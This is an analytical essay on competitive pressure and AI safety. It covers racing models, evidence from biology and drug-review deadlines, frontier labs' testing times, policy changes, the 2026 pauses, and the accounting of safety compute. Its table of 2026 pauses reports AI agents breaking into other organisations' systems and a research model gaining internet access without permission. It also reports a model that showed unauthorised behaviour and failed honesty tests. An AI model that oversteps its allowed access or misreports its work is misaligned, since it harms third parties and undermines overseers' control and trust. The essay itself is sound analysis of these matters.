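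Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team could do better by changing only its own choice. Suppose team A has a capability of 0.8, team B has 0.6, e is 0.5, and both teams know these values. B can win only if its safety is more than 0.2 below A's. The table shows what B can expect at different safety levels for A.

| A's safety | B's payoff if it just undercuts A | B's payoff if it lets A win |
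|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.15 |

A therefore has to lower its safety to 0.4 before B stops gaining by going lower. In general, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. Here that is 0.2 ÷ 0.5 = 0.4, so the chance of disaster is 60%. If A's lead were twice as large, the chance would be 20%.

Team A wins the race, but it would also have won if both teams had been completely safe. The payoffs would then have been 1 for A and 0.5 for B, compared with expected payoffs of 0.4 and 0.2 in the race. The only effect of competition in this example is to make disaster more likely.

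The formulas in the report also give the average chance of disaster over all possible capabilities.

| Case | Teams know nobody's capability, even their own | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 0.5, µ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams instead of two | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| e = 1 instead of 0.5 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| µ = 2 instead of 1 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

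Greater enmity makes disaster more likely, and a higher µ makes it less likely because teams then gain less by skimping on safety. More teams usually increase the danger too, except when each team knows only its own capability and µ is high. If µ is 4 and enmity is 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 4.7% to 4.0%. Here, only the least capable teams cut safety, and a larger field makes it less likely that one of them wins.

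The effect of information surprised Armstrong and colleagues. Disaster is least likely when teams don't know even their own capability. Each then faces the same choice. Cutting safety by a small amount, ε, raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. But the cut also adds a risk of ε in the 1/n of cases in which it would have won anyway, where n is the number of teams. The gain and loss balance when

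s = µ ÷ (e × n)

With two teams, e = 0.5 and µ = 1, the result is complete safety. Teams that know they are weak, or that a rival is close, have more reason to take risks.

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates the model for companies and adds a formula for what each can expect to earn. With two teams that know each other's capabilities, e = 0.5 and µ = 1, each team expects to earn 0.44 before it learns its own capability. If both had to be completely safe, each would expect to earn 0.75. Both would therefore prefer a binding rule, even though neither would follow it alone.

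The percentages depend on the assumption that an AI built with no precautions always causes a disaster, so they aren't forecasts. The assumption of a single race with one winner also fits today's market badly, because developers keep earning after they lose the lead, though it fits better if executives believe that the first company to reach some level of capability will gain a lasting advantage. The model's full-information case is fairly realistic, since benchmark scores give developers a rough idea of one another's capabilities. Leads are also short, which is when the model's leading team takes the fewest precautions.

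### Cooperation and the size of the safety tax

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield consider when developers would be careful together in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). They identify five conditions that make this more likely:

- High trust: a developer expects the others to be careful too.
- Shared upside: it gains a lot if everyone is careful.
- Low exposure: it loses little if it is careful and the others aren't.
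- Low advantage: it gains little by cutting corners while the others are careful.
- Shared downside: it loses a lot if nobody is careful.

Rising costs, scarce staff and investor expectations mainly increase how much a developer can lose when a rival does less safety work. In the two-team example, if team A is completely safe and team B undercuts it on safety, A's expected payoff falls from 1 to 0.4, while B's rises by less, from 0.5 to 0.8.

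Askell and her co-authors think some of the obstacles are misunderstandings. Developers may focus too much on whether they are ahead of others, or believe their interests conflict more than they do, and accurate information would help with both. This is compatible with the racing model, in which the harmful information is about how capable each team is.

*To regulate or not* (2019) divides the safety tax into two burdens, the direct cost of precautions and the slower progress they cause. Suppose two developers compete on a project that takes 100 rounds with precautions and 80 without. This comparison of their earnings per round leaves out the direct cost and any income along the way. If both skip precautions, they finish 25% faster, so both earn more if the chance of a disaster that wipes out the prize is below 20%. A developer that skips them alone also takes the whole prize instead of half,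 so it gains if the chance is below 60%. Between 20% and 60%, each developer has a reason to skip precautions even though both would be better off keeping them.

In that model, the risk falls only on the developer that skips precautions, so competition can reduce safety work even if that developer bears the entire loss. The problem is worse if others bear part of the loss, but the argument can hold without that premise.

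*Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) adds the possibility that customers discover when a developer has ignored safety. In each round, developers share the market in proportion to their speed, but one that is exposed earns nothing. A developer that ignores safety and is 25% faster than a careful rival gets 55.6% of the market instead of 50%. If the chance of exposure is above 10%, its expected share is lower than if it had been careful too. This supports the objection that customers pay for reliability, but only for failings that they can discover in time. Including the direct cost of precautions and the prize for finishing first would raise the threshold above 10%.

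These models assume that developers calculate their best choice. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports a test of how people behave in a race. Paired participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development without knowing when the race would end. They chose the unsafe option more often when they were behind or when their opponent had just chosen it, and less often when they were ahead. Their attitude to risk affected their choices less than the state of the race did. The researchers describe these analyses as exploratory, and the participants, unlike developers, had no safety team, board or customers. But the result matches the racing model's prediction that a comfortable lead makes the leader more careful.

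### Rushed work in structural biology

Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and other large molecules, and they compete to publish first. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) used this field to measure how competition affects the quality of research. The field's shared archive, the Protein Data Bank, records when researchers collected their data and when they submitted the finished structure, along with objective measures of how well each structure fits the data.

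The two economists predicted how many citations each structure would attract from facts that researchers knew before they started. They compared structures at the 90th percentile of this "potential" with those at the 10th. Researchers working on high-potential structures were 4 percentage points, or 60%, more likely to be in a race with another team. They finished about two and a half months sooner, on projects that typically took 1.8 years from data collection to submission, and the quality of their structures was about 0.7 standard deviations lower.

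Hill and Stein controlled for the size and complexity of each structure, in case important proteins are harder to work on, but this reduced the quality gap by only 10%. The gap also remained when they compared projects by the same lead researcher, so careless scientists choosing the most important proteins can't explain it.

The study's best test uses publicly funded groups assigned to map as many kinds of protein as possible. These groups published 19% of their structures, compared with 83% for other scientists, so they had less reason to race. If difficulty caused the lower quality, the groups' work on high-potential proteins should have suffered as much as other scientists' work did. It suffered less, and the groups spent slightly longer on those proteins. In a separate survey experiment across several sciences, researchers told to imagine strong competition said they would work faster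 and do fewer quality checks.

Competition can reduce safety work even when the winner doesn't take everything. *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2023) found that biology teams beaten to a result were only 2.6% less likely to publish, though they received less attention than the winners. AI developers that come second also keep much of their business, so this evidence is useful in cases that the winner-takes-all model doesn't fit.

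This evidence applies well to one part of the argument, that skilled people who care about their work check it less when a rival may finish first. It is less useful for assessing harm to outsiders, since the database measures accuracy. Later teams also recovered most of the lost quality, at an estimated cost of $1.5 billion to $8.8 billion since 1971. An AI developer can often correct a released model too, but can't undo harm the model has already caused.

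### Deadlines for drug reviews

A second source of evidence is the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines in the United States. In 1992, Congress let it collect fees from drug companies in return for reviewing most new drugs within set times. Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, found that approvals then clustered just before the deadlines. Urgent drugs had a six-month limit, and those still under review were about eight times as likely to be approved in the sixth month as in the fourth. By the eighth month, the approval rate had fallen to about a twelfth of its peak. There was no such peak before 1992.

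The researchers also followed 337 drugs that the FDA approved from 1993 to 2007. Drugs approved in the last two months before the agency's deadline had 3.27 times the odds of later needing a new "black-box" warning, the most serious kind on an American label, and 6.92 times the odds of being withdrawn for safety reasons. An odds ratio of 3.27 would raise a 5% chance to about 15%.

These results are disputed. Daniel Carpenter corrected the figures in 2008 after the FDA found mistakes in an earlier version of the research, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*. In the corrected data, 15% of 88 drugs approved near the deadline had serious safety problems, compared with 5% of 226 other drugs. Those percentages represent about 13 and 11 drugs, so a few missing or misdated warnings could change the result considerably. In *Time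 Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli corrected what they considered errors in the 2012 data and allowed for other differences between the drugs. They found the link neither robust nor statistically significant. Nardinelli was an FDA economist when the dispute began, so he had an institutional interest in it, though this doesn't make the analysis wrong.

Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, avoided part of the dispute by studying dates with no legal force. Across the United States, the European Union, Japan, China and South Korea, regulators approved 18.64% of drugs in December, more than twice the share of an average month. Approvals also rose at the end of each month and before major national holidays. Drugs approved in these periods had more reported side effects, including deaths, even after the researchers controlled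 for the disease, market size and urgency of review. Side-effect reports are an imperfect measure, partly because widely used drugs produce more of them. The researchers also note that faster approval could benefit patients overall if regulators are normally too cautious.

A drug regulator has no competitor that can overtake it, so the drug studies don't show that competition reduces safety work. They are more relevant to how deadlines affect careful organisations. Carpenter and colleagues argue that the penalty for missing a deadline is certain and quick, whereas the harm from a poor decision is uncertain and may appear years later. A frontier developer faces a similar imbalance when a rival is about to release a model. But unlike a regulator, it can usually move its own release date. It also profits from releasing early and loses customers if the product fails, so it could have a stronger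 incentive than a regulator either to rush or to take care. Because their data are disputed, the drug studies are weaker support than the biology study.

### What developers would have to do

If the argument holds in frontier AI, a developer will test for less time, or less thoroughly, when it has fallen behind or expects a rival's release than when it has a clear lead. The best comparison is between releases by the same company, because developers differ in how much they care about safety. The number of days spent testing is not a sufficient measure, since better tools can make a shorter test equally thorough.

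If the argument is right, cuts should also fall mostly on work that customers can't see. A developer under pressure that kept improving reliability but dropped tests for rare dangerous abilities would fit the argument. Equal cuts to every department would look more like an ordinary shortage of money.

If the argument is right, developers that delay models should lose something, such as customers, staff or access to funding. If they repeatedly delay and lose very little, the first two premises are wrong or much weaker than they seem. Executives might still hurry because they fear a loss that wouldn't happen, but better information could then relieve the pressure.

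The most direct evidence would come from a rule or agreement that binds all the main developers. If the argument is right, companies that had declined to do a piece of safety work alone should accept it willingly under such a rule, and those with the most to lose from acting alone should change their behaviour most. If a developer resists the work even when every rival has to do it, competition wasn't the reason it had declined.

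## Release dates, testing time and withheld models

OpenAI's testers had about six months with GPT-4 before its release in March 2023, when no other developer had a comparable model. By May 2024 rivals had caught up, and OpenAI fitted GPT-4o's tests for catastrophic risks into one week. This is consistent with developers testing less once they lose their lead. But the two models also differed in other ways, and in 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both held models back while rivals were close.

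### Releases that staff considered hurried

GPT-4o was the first model that OpenAI tested under its Preparedness Framework, its policy for judging whether a model could cause catastrophic harm. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni*, three people told the Washington Post that safety team members felt pressured to speed up the tests to meet a launch date set by the company's leaders. OpenAI had invited employees to a launch party before the tests began, and one source said, "We basically failed at the process."

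A member of OpenAI's preparedness team also told the newspaper that the schedule had been "squeezed" and that the company was rethinking its approach, as the Washington Examiner's *OpenAI crunched safety testing in one week* reported. OpenAI acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its safety team but denied cutting corners, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI reportedly sent RSVPs for GPT-4o's launch party even before testing began*.

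The short schedule may have done little harm. Employees expected the model to pass, according to the Sun Journal, and many were dismayed mainly because the company treated its new procedure as an afterthought. OpenAI's *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024), published about three months after the launch, rated the model's overall risk as medium, the highest rating at which the framework allowed a release. OpenAI launched the model one day before Google's annual developer conference, which suggests that it chose the date with a rival in mind. But companies often time announcements this way for publicity, and OpenAI could have started testing earlier and kept the same date.

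In April 2025, eight people told the Financial Times that OpenAI now gave staff and outside groups only days to evaluate new models, and that the tests had become less thorough, according to Investing.com's *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reported that some testers had less than a week. The Financial Times's sources blamed competition with companies such as Google, Meta and xAI. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that some of its dangerous abilities had emerged only after two months.

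OpenAI told the newspaper that automated tests had made its evaluations faster. That is plausible, since software can put thousands of questions to a model overnight. But an automated test finds only what its designers thought to look for, so it might miss something that took two months of exploration to discover. On the other hand, six months is a generous baseline, because GPT-4 was the first model of its kind and OpenAI had to invent many of the tests. By 2025 it was releasing more models, and some were modest updates.

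Google released Gemini 3 on 18 November 2025. About two weeks later, Sam Altman declared a "code red" in a memo to OpenAI's staff and put off work on advertising and other products to improve ChatGPT. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December, 23 days after Gemini 3 and about a month after GPT-5.1. According to press reports, OpenAI had brought the date forward, although some employees wanted more time to improve the model. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's products, said the model had been in development for months and the code red wasn't the reason for releasing it that week.

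A rival's success clearly changed OpenAI's priorities here. The episode is weaker evidence about safety work, because the employees reportedly wanted time to improve the product rather than test it longer. OpenAI also delayed advertising, so it seems to have worried more about losing users than about revenue that quarter.

### Safety policies that take rivals into account

OpenAI and Anthropic have both changed their safety policies to allow for what competitors do.

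| Company | Earlier rule | Later rule |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | From December 2023: release a model only if its risk, after safeguards, is medium or lower | From April 2025: safeguards may be reduced if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable ones |
| Anthropic | From September 2023: pause training or hold back a model whenever the required safeguards aren't ready | From February 2026: no promise to pause without a significant lead over competitors |

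OpenAI can use its provision only if it confirms that the rival's system has changed the risk, judges that weaker safeguards wouldn't meaningfully add to that risk, publicly announces the change in safeguards, and remains more protective than the rival. It appears never to have announced such a change. Anthropic's policy had already contained a similar provision since October 2024. It let Anthropic lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent protection, provided that Anthropic acknowledged the danger and pressed the American government to regulate.

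OpenAI's reason was that its safeguards can do less once a similar system is available without them. This is a good argument about misuse. If a criminal can get the same help from a rival's model, OpenAI's refusal protects few people, and OpenAI still loses some legitimate customers. The argument is much weaker for accidents in which a developer loses control of its own model, because a rival's carelessness doesn't make OpenAI's model any safer. If a rival has a 5% chance of causing such an accident and OpenAI has a 1% chance, the chance of at least one accident is about 6%. If OpenAI relaxed its safeguards and its chance rose to 3%, the combined chance would be nearly 8%.

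Anthropic's original promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy applied regardless of what its rivals did. Version 3.0 of the policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and adds regular public risk reports. The company argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that one-sided commitments made little sense while competitors were pressing ahead.

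Anthropic gave two reasons besides competition. It said that determining whether a model had crossed a danger threshold had proved hard, and that a single company might be unable to provide some of the strongest safeguards. Both problems would exist without rivals, but they could have justified better tests or a different list of safeguards, while the exception for a developer without a significant lead depends only on competition.

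That exception closely resembles the racing model of Armstrong and colleagues, in which the leading team takes more precautions the further ahead it is. These policies are unusually direct evidence for the argument because, before any particular release, each company wrote down that it might do less if others did less. But they show only what a company allows itself to do, and Anthropic has since been more cautious than its new policy seems to require.

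### Training and releases held back in 2026

In the second half of 2026, three developers held back training or a release. The reasons in the table are the companies' own.

| Decision | What set it off | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI paused part of its reinforcement learning in August | Its agents had broken into another company's systems in July | The pause lasted two weeks, and its largest planned run waited until 28 August |
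| Anthropic halted outside cybersecurity tests and paused riskier training in August | Its models had broken into three organisations' systems during tests | The training pause lasted several weeks |
| Meta delayed a Muse model | The company had safety and security concerns | Meta launched the Muse family in September |
| OpenAI paused training of its most capable models in September | A research model had gained internet access without permission | Training resumed on 1 October |
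| OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September | The model had failed safety and alignment tests | OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November |
| Anthropic delayed pre-training of its next model | No incident, but the company wanted better security and alignment | Training is due to start in January 2027 |

The pauses that followed break-ins are weak evidence that developers resist commercial pressure. Even a company that cared only about profit would have reason to pause after a break-in, since a second one could bring lawsuits, investigations and the loss of business customers. OpenAI's September pause was also brief. The company resumed training on 1 October, less than two weeks after the incident, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

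Meta had the most freedom to wait, because its advertising profits would continue whether or not it released Muse that month. Mark Zuckerberg cited the delay while arguing that the whole industry did not need to slow down, so he had an interest in presenting the delay as proof that developers can restrain themselves.

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. On 28 September, six days after Anthropic released Opus 5.5, OpenAI announced that it would hold the model back. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It had become more persistent at finishing tasks, but OpenAI had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour. The model had also failed tests of honesty, according to *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety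 tests* (Stanciuc, 2026).

According to the argument, a developer that has just lost ground should be especially reluctant to withhold a finished model. OpenAI withheld one anyway, while it was trying to raise money. But a model that exceeds its instructions or misreports its work is a bad product, so OpenAI also had a commercial reason to wait.

### Anthropic's delays

Anthropic held back Mythos, its most capable model at the time, from February to June 2026. According to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post by Tech Trenches, Dario Amodei wrote in October that the delay had probably lost the company "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Anthropic thought it was well ahead when the delay began, which fits the prediction that developers are more careful when they have a comfortable lead.

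Amodei called the six-week delay to pre-training "substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, WPXI reported. An estimate by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, supports him. After examining internal data and interviewing staff, METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that speed, six weeks bring about as much progress as twelve did in late 2025.

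Anthropic won't lose all of that progress, because it has continued smaller research projects during the delay, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). The company has also been short of computing capacity. Starting a large training run later leaves more chips for customers in the meantime, which could reduce the cost of the delay, though there is no evidence that Anthropic delayed for this reason.

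Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date. But Anthropic had already mentioned the delay in its prospectus on 26 October, as a postponement of "more than a month" to improve protection against theft. Because a false prospectus carries legal risk, even this critic believes that Anthropic did postpone the training run.

Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models, and Amodei wrote of "costly delays", according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The company wants to get better at detecting misuse first. It has recent models to sell in the meantime, having released Opus 5.5 in September and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading.

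A developer that withholds a model loses some revenue but can still use the model for its own research. In November, Anthropic began a trial rule that delays some of this use. When a model advances the frontier, Anthropic waits 14 days after training ends before using it for research into more capable models. Work on safety and security is exempt. The rule affects the pace of research more directly than withholding a release does, but Anthropic decides which projects count as safety work. Fourteen days is also short compared with the months it can take to develop a successor.

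Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, judges that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when this hurts the company, sometimes doesn't, and sometimes faces circumstances that leave it no choice. The record of 2026 supports this mixed view. In February, Anthropic dropped a promise to pause. In the autumn, it delayed a training run without being obliged to, but it released three models between Amodei's first call for a slower pace and the listing.

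### What the delays cost

Press reports put OpenAI's annual recurring revenue at over $40 billion in mid-August. On 29 September, Axios reported that it was nearly $70 billion, citing unnamed sources. If both figures were right and measured the same thing, revenue rose by roughly 70% in less than seven weeks. Most of the company's pauses fell within that period.

The $70 billion figure is hard to reconcile with others. At that rate, OpenAI would have taken in about $5.8 billion in September. Its revenue for the whole quarter was about $10 billion, which would leave $4.2 billion for July and August, an annual rate of about $25 billion. The Wall Street Journal later put annualized revenue at about $50 billion at the end of November. The $70 billion figure may have included contracts that customers had signed but not yet started paying for, or it may have been wrong.

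The more modest figures imply growth of about 1.4% a week from mid-August to the end of November. If the August and September pauses together delayed every later product by three weeks, and revenue fell three weeks behind as a result, annualized revenue at the end of November would have been about 4%, or roughly $2 billion, lower than without the pauses. An effect of that size would be impossible to detect in published figures that differ by $20 billion.

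Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra could have cost OpenAI more. GPT-6.2 Astra came out two and a half to seven weeks after GPT-6.1 Astra would have, depending on which date in October had been planned. By the same calculation, that delay would have reduced revenue by 3% to 9%. The delay might therefore explain part of OpenAI's shortfall against its internal target in November. But customers may also have moved to Claude or Gemini for other reasons, or the target may have been too high.

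Rankings don't clearly show that shelving GPT-6.1 Astra hurt OpenAI's position either. GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 shared first place on the Artificial Analysis index of model capability on 7 September, with a score of 53. By the end of the month, Opus 5.5 led with 58. OpenAI had lost the lead before it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, though the decision may have delayed its chance to regain it. Short leads like this are common even when no developer holds back a model.

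Funding became somewhat harder for OpenAI, which had already postponed its listing. In late September, it was reportedly seeking a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. In November it got $1.25 trillion, which was 11% lower but 47% above the $852 billion valuation in its March funding round. AI shares had fallen in the meantime and OpenAI was still losing heavily, so the lower valuation doesn't show that investors punished it for caution.

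Anthropic provides better evidence on funding. Its prospectus disclosed the training delay more than three weeks before the listing, and demand for the shares was still strong. That demand is more informative than the share price jump on 30 November, when part of the news was already public. It suggests that a developer can disclose a short delay without losing access to capital, but it doesn't show that investors would accept a long one, especially since Anthropic released new models shortly before the sale.

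The cost of withholding Mythos is harder to judge. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its lead for the sake of its mission. Yet its revenue more than doubled in the second quarter of 2026, when Mythos was unavailable to most customers for much of the quarter. Sales might have grown faster with Mythos, but Anthropic was already struggling to supply enough computing power, and a large new model might have taken chips from existing products. If so, the delay cost Anthropic less revenue than its length suggests.

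### Whether delays drive staff away

Reports from inside the companies have so far largely been evidence against the argument's further prediction that researchers will leave a developer that slows down. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* reports that some wanted the companies to stop training new models, while others thought they could solve the problems. Some employees feared that executives would put profits before safety.

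An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* quotes Anthropic's spokesperson as saying that the company might "slow down or hold back even when it costs us". The employees' fear is not evidence that executives had already put profit first. Worried employees are also more likely to speak to a reporter, so these sources may not represent their colleagues.

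Amodei argues that competition for staff can encourage safety work. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, it asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become more interested in the practice. If so, scarce talent creates some pressure for caution as well as for speed. He has an obvious interest in saying this, and Mowshowitz worries that candidates may exaggerate how much they care about such practices to fit in at Anthropic. Amodei also accepts that commercial competition can drive a race to the bottom, a danger he raised in his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026).

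### Why a cheap pause proves little

The first premise of the argument could still be right even if the pauses of August and September cost almost nothing. It concerns a developer that falls behind its rivals, but OpenAI and Anthropic both restricted training in August, so neither had much time to get ahead of the other. Both also kept selling their existing models, and neither paused long enough to miss a whole generation of models.

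Some rivals kept up their pace later in the year. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra for professional use in mid-November and a ChatGPT version of the related GPT-6.2 Sol six days later, according to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026). Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), from the partisan site Freedom Bunker. Google said that the last of them, Gemini 4 Neon, ranked first on an index of coding agents. Much of Anthropic's revenue depends on products of this kind.

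Anthropic's current delay will therefore test the argument better than the summer pauses did, especially if the company extends the delay. But a model whose training starts in January will take months to reach customers, so any loss of sales would appear in Anthropic's accounts later in 2027.

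## How much money, computing and staff safety work receives

In one week of July 2026, Anthropic used about 6% of its research compute for safety work. No other frontier developer appears to have published a comparable figure. The 6% depends on what Anthropic counted as safety work. The company included alignment (making models behave as intended), interpretability (finding out what happens inside them) and evaluations, according to Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026). If computing advanced safety and capability equally, Anthropic counted it as capability work, according to Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*.

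### What counts as safety work

Because much safety work also improves the product, a developer has to choose how much of it to count as safety. Suppose a developer uses 6% of its research compute purely for safety, 74% purely for capability, and 20% for work that serves both purposes. Its safety share is 6% if it leaves out the shared work, 16% if it counts half, and 26% if it counts all. A developer could honestly report any of these, so shares from companies with different counting rules aren't comparable.

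The share going to safety also depends on which total is used. Tom's Hardware estimated that at least 66% of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to training, research and internal use, so 6% of research compute is about 4% of all its compute. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* described the figure as 6% to 12% of the company's computing resources going to "safety monitoring", which is a larger total than research compute and a narrower activity than safety work. The 12% applied only to research compute that AI agents directed.

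Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, think the boundary is too fuzzy to classify work perfectly. They would count ambiguous work as capability research so that companies can't escape a limit by relabelling projects. Anthropic treats shared work similarly, which probably understates how much of its research helps safety.

### Staff, compute and time

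Outsiders could check three quantities more easily than they could check a "safety budget".

| Measure | What to count | What developers publish | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | People who work mostly on safety, as a share of research staff | Apparently no regular count | A company can change job titles without changing the work |
| Compute | Chip-hours for safety research, as a share of research chip-hours | Anthropic's 6%, for 13–20 July 2026 | Much safety research needs few chips |
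| Time before release | Days from the first tests of a nearly finished model to its release | Occasional figures, such as OpenAI's six months for GPT-4 | Better tools can make a shorter test equally thorough |

A week is also a short sample. If a developer uses 6 of its 100 units of research compute for safety and then starts a training run that needs another 50 units, the safety share drops from 6% to 4%, even though safety projects still use 6 units.

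In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that each company log the chip-hours of everything it runs and publish totals by purpose. They think extra auditing could limit the error to about 6%, even if companies tried to cheat. That would be accurate enough to confirm the change in their example, where capability research falls from 66% of compute to 20%. But if they mean 6% of all compute, the error would be larger than Anthropic's entire safety share.

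The draft of Anthropic's prospectus that Reuters saw in September gave no figure for spending on safety research, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*. The public version describes compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and doesn't explain how the company divides it. If the July week was typical and the two definitions of research match, Tom's Hardware's estimate of $5.93 billion for training, research and internal use implies that safety research used roughly $360 million of compute in the first half of 2026. That figure excludes salaries and most security spending.

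### OpenAI's 20% promise

In July 2023, OpenAI promised to dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the problem of controlling AI systems far more capable than people. The promise covered only compute OpenAI had secured by that month. The South China Morning Post left out "to date" in its report, which made the promise sound much larger. A new Superalignment team under Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike would lead the research, but OpenAI didn't promise all the compute to that team because it expected many others to contribute.

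Even the team didn't know what the promise meant, according to a source quoted by Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*. It could have been 20% each year, 5% each year, or 1% or 2% for three years with most of the compute in the fourth. The difference is large because OpenAI's compute was growing so fast:

share after t years = starting share ÷ (yearly growth factor)^t

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute spending is tripling every year. If OpenAI had secured 100 units of compute a year in July 2023 and its supply then grew at that rate, it would have 100 units in the first year and 2,700 in the fourth.

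| Meaning of the promise | Share in year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | All four years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of whatever OpenAI has | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 20 units every year | 20% | 6.7% | 2.2% | 0.7% | 2% |
| 5 units every year | 5% | 1.7% | 0.6% | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| 1 unit for three years, then 17 | 1% | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.6% | 0.5% |

At this rate of growth, a fixed amount of compute loses half its share of the total about every seven and a half months. OpenAI could have kept its promise in full and still been using less than 1% of its compute for this research by the fourth year.

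Six people familiar with the team told Kahn that it never received anything close to 20% of the compute secured by July 2023. It got a much smaller amount through OpenAI's quarterly budget, and the company's leaders routinely refused its requests for extra chips between budget meetings. A later New Yorker investigation put the team's share at 1–2%, according to daily.dev's short summary, *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*.

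OpenAI may not have broken its promise, because it had until 2027 to supply the compute and work by other teams could have counted. But it disbanded the Superalignment team after ten months and didn't respond to Kahn's request for comment. The promise clearly didn't entitle the team to chips on request.

### Why safety researchers resigned

Sutskever and Leike both left OpenAI in May 2024. The company reassigned their team's roughly 25 members, and Goldman (2024) cited a Bloomberg report that the team's work would become part of broader research. Leike wrote that he had long disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's "core priorities", as quoted in Popular Science's *OpenAI dissolved its team dedicated to preventing rogue AI*. He also wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled to get compute. At least six other safety researchers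 had left in the preceding months. One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, said he had lost trust in the leadership's ability to handle very capable AI responsibly.

Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, thanked Leike and wrote that the company had to keep stepping up its safety work "to match the stakes of each new model". They wanted to emphasize testing models in development much more than theories about how to control future ones. In the passages Kahn quotes, they did not confirm or deny the shortage of compute.

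Their reply suggests another explanation for the refusals: OpenAI's leaders considered the team's research less useful than Leike did. Office politics may also have mattered. Five sources told Kahn that the team's access to chips got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to dismiss Altman, though another said the shortage had existed from the beginning. A different chief executive might have given the team more, even with the same customers and the same number of chips. The episode is good evidence that safety research lost a competition for compute, but weaker evidence that it would have lost under any leader.

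Resignations are a poor measure of how widespread such complaints are, because anyone who publicly explained why they left OpenAI once risked losing a lot of money. When Leike left, OpenAI required departing employees to sign an agreement that let it take back their vested shares if they criticised the company. Altman said that he hadn't known about this provision, that OpenAI had never enforced it, and that the company would change it.

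Ghaffary reported that Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". His complaint was about the whole industry, so a larger safety budget at Anthropic might not have persuaded him to stay.

### Outside gradings and reassigned engineers

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for stricter control of AI, publishes the best-known grades of developers' safety practices. For its July 2025 index, a panel of experts graded seven companies on 33 indicators, using public documents and a questionnaire. Anthropic came first with a C+, followed by OpenAI (C) and Google DeepMind (C−). The grades depend on the panel's judgement, and companies that publish a lot tend to score higher. The index doesn't measure budgets, so a company with a well-written policy but too few people to carry it out could still do well.

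METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report that covers AI research and development, with access to some unpublished material, and found that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. METR thought a survey about the use of Anthropic's models provided little evidence about overall risk, partly because of its sample size and the way it framed its questions. Anthropic made this criticism possible by publishing the report and giving METR additional material, whereas developers that publish no such reports avoid this kind of criticism.

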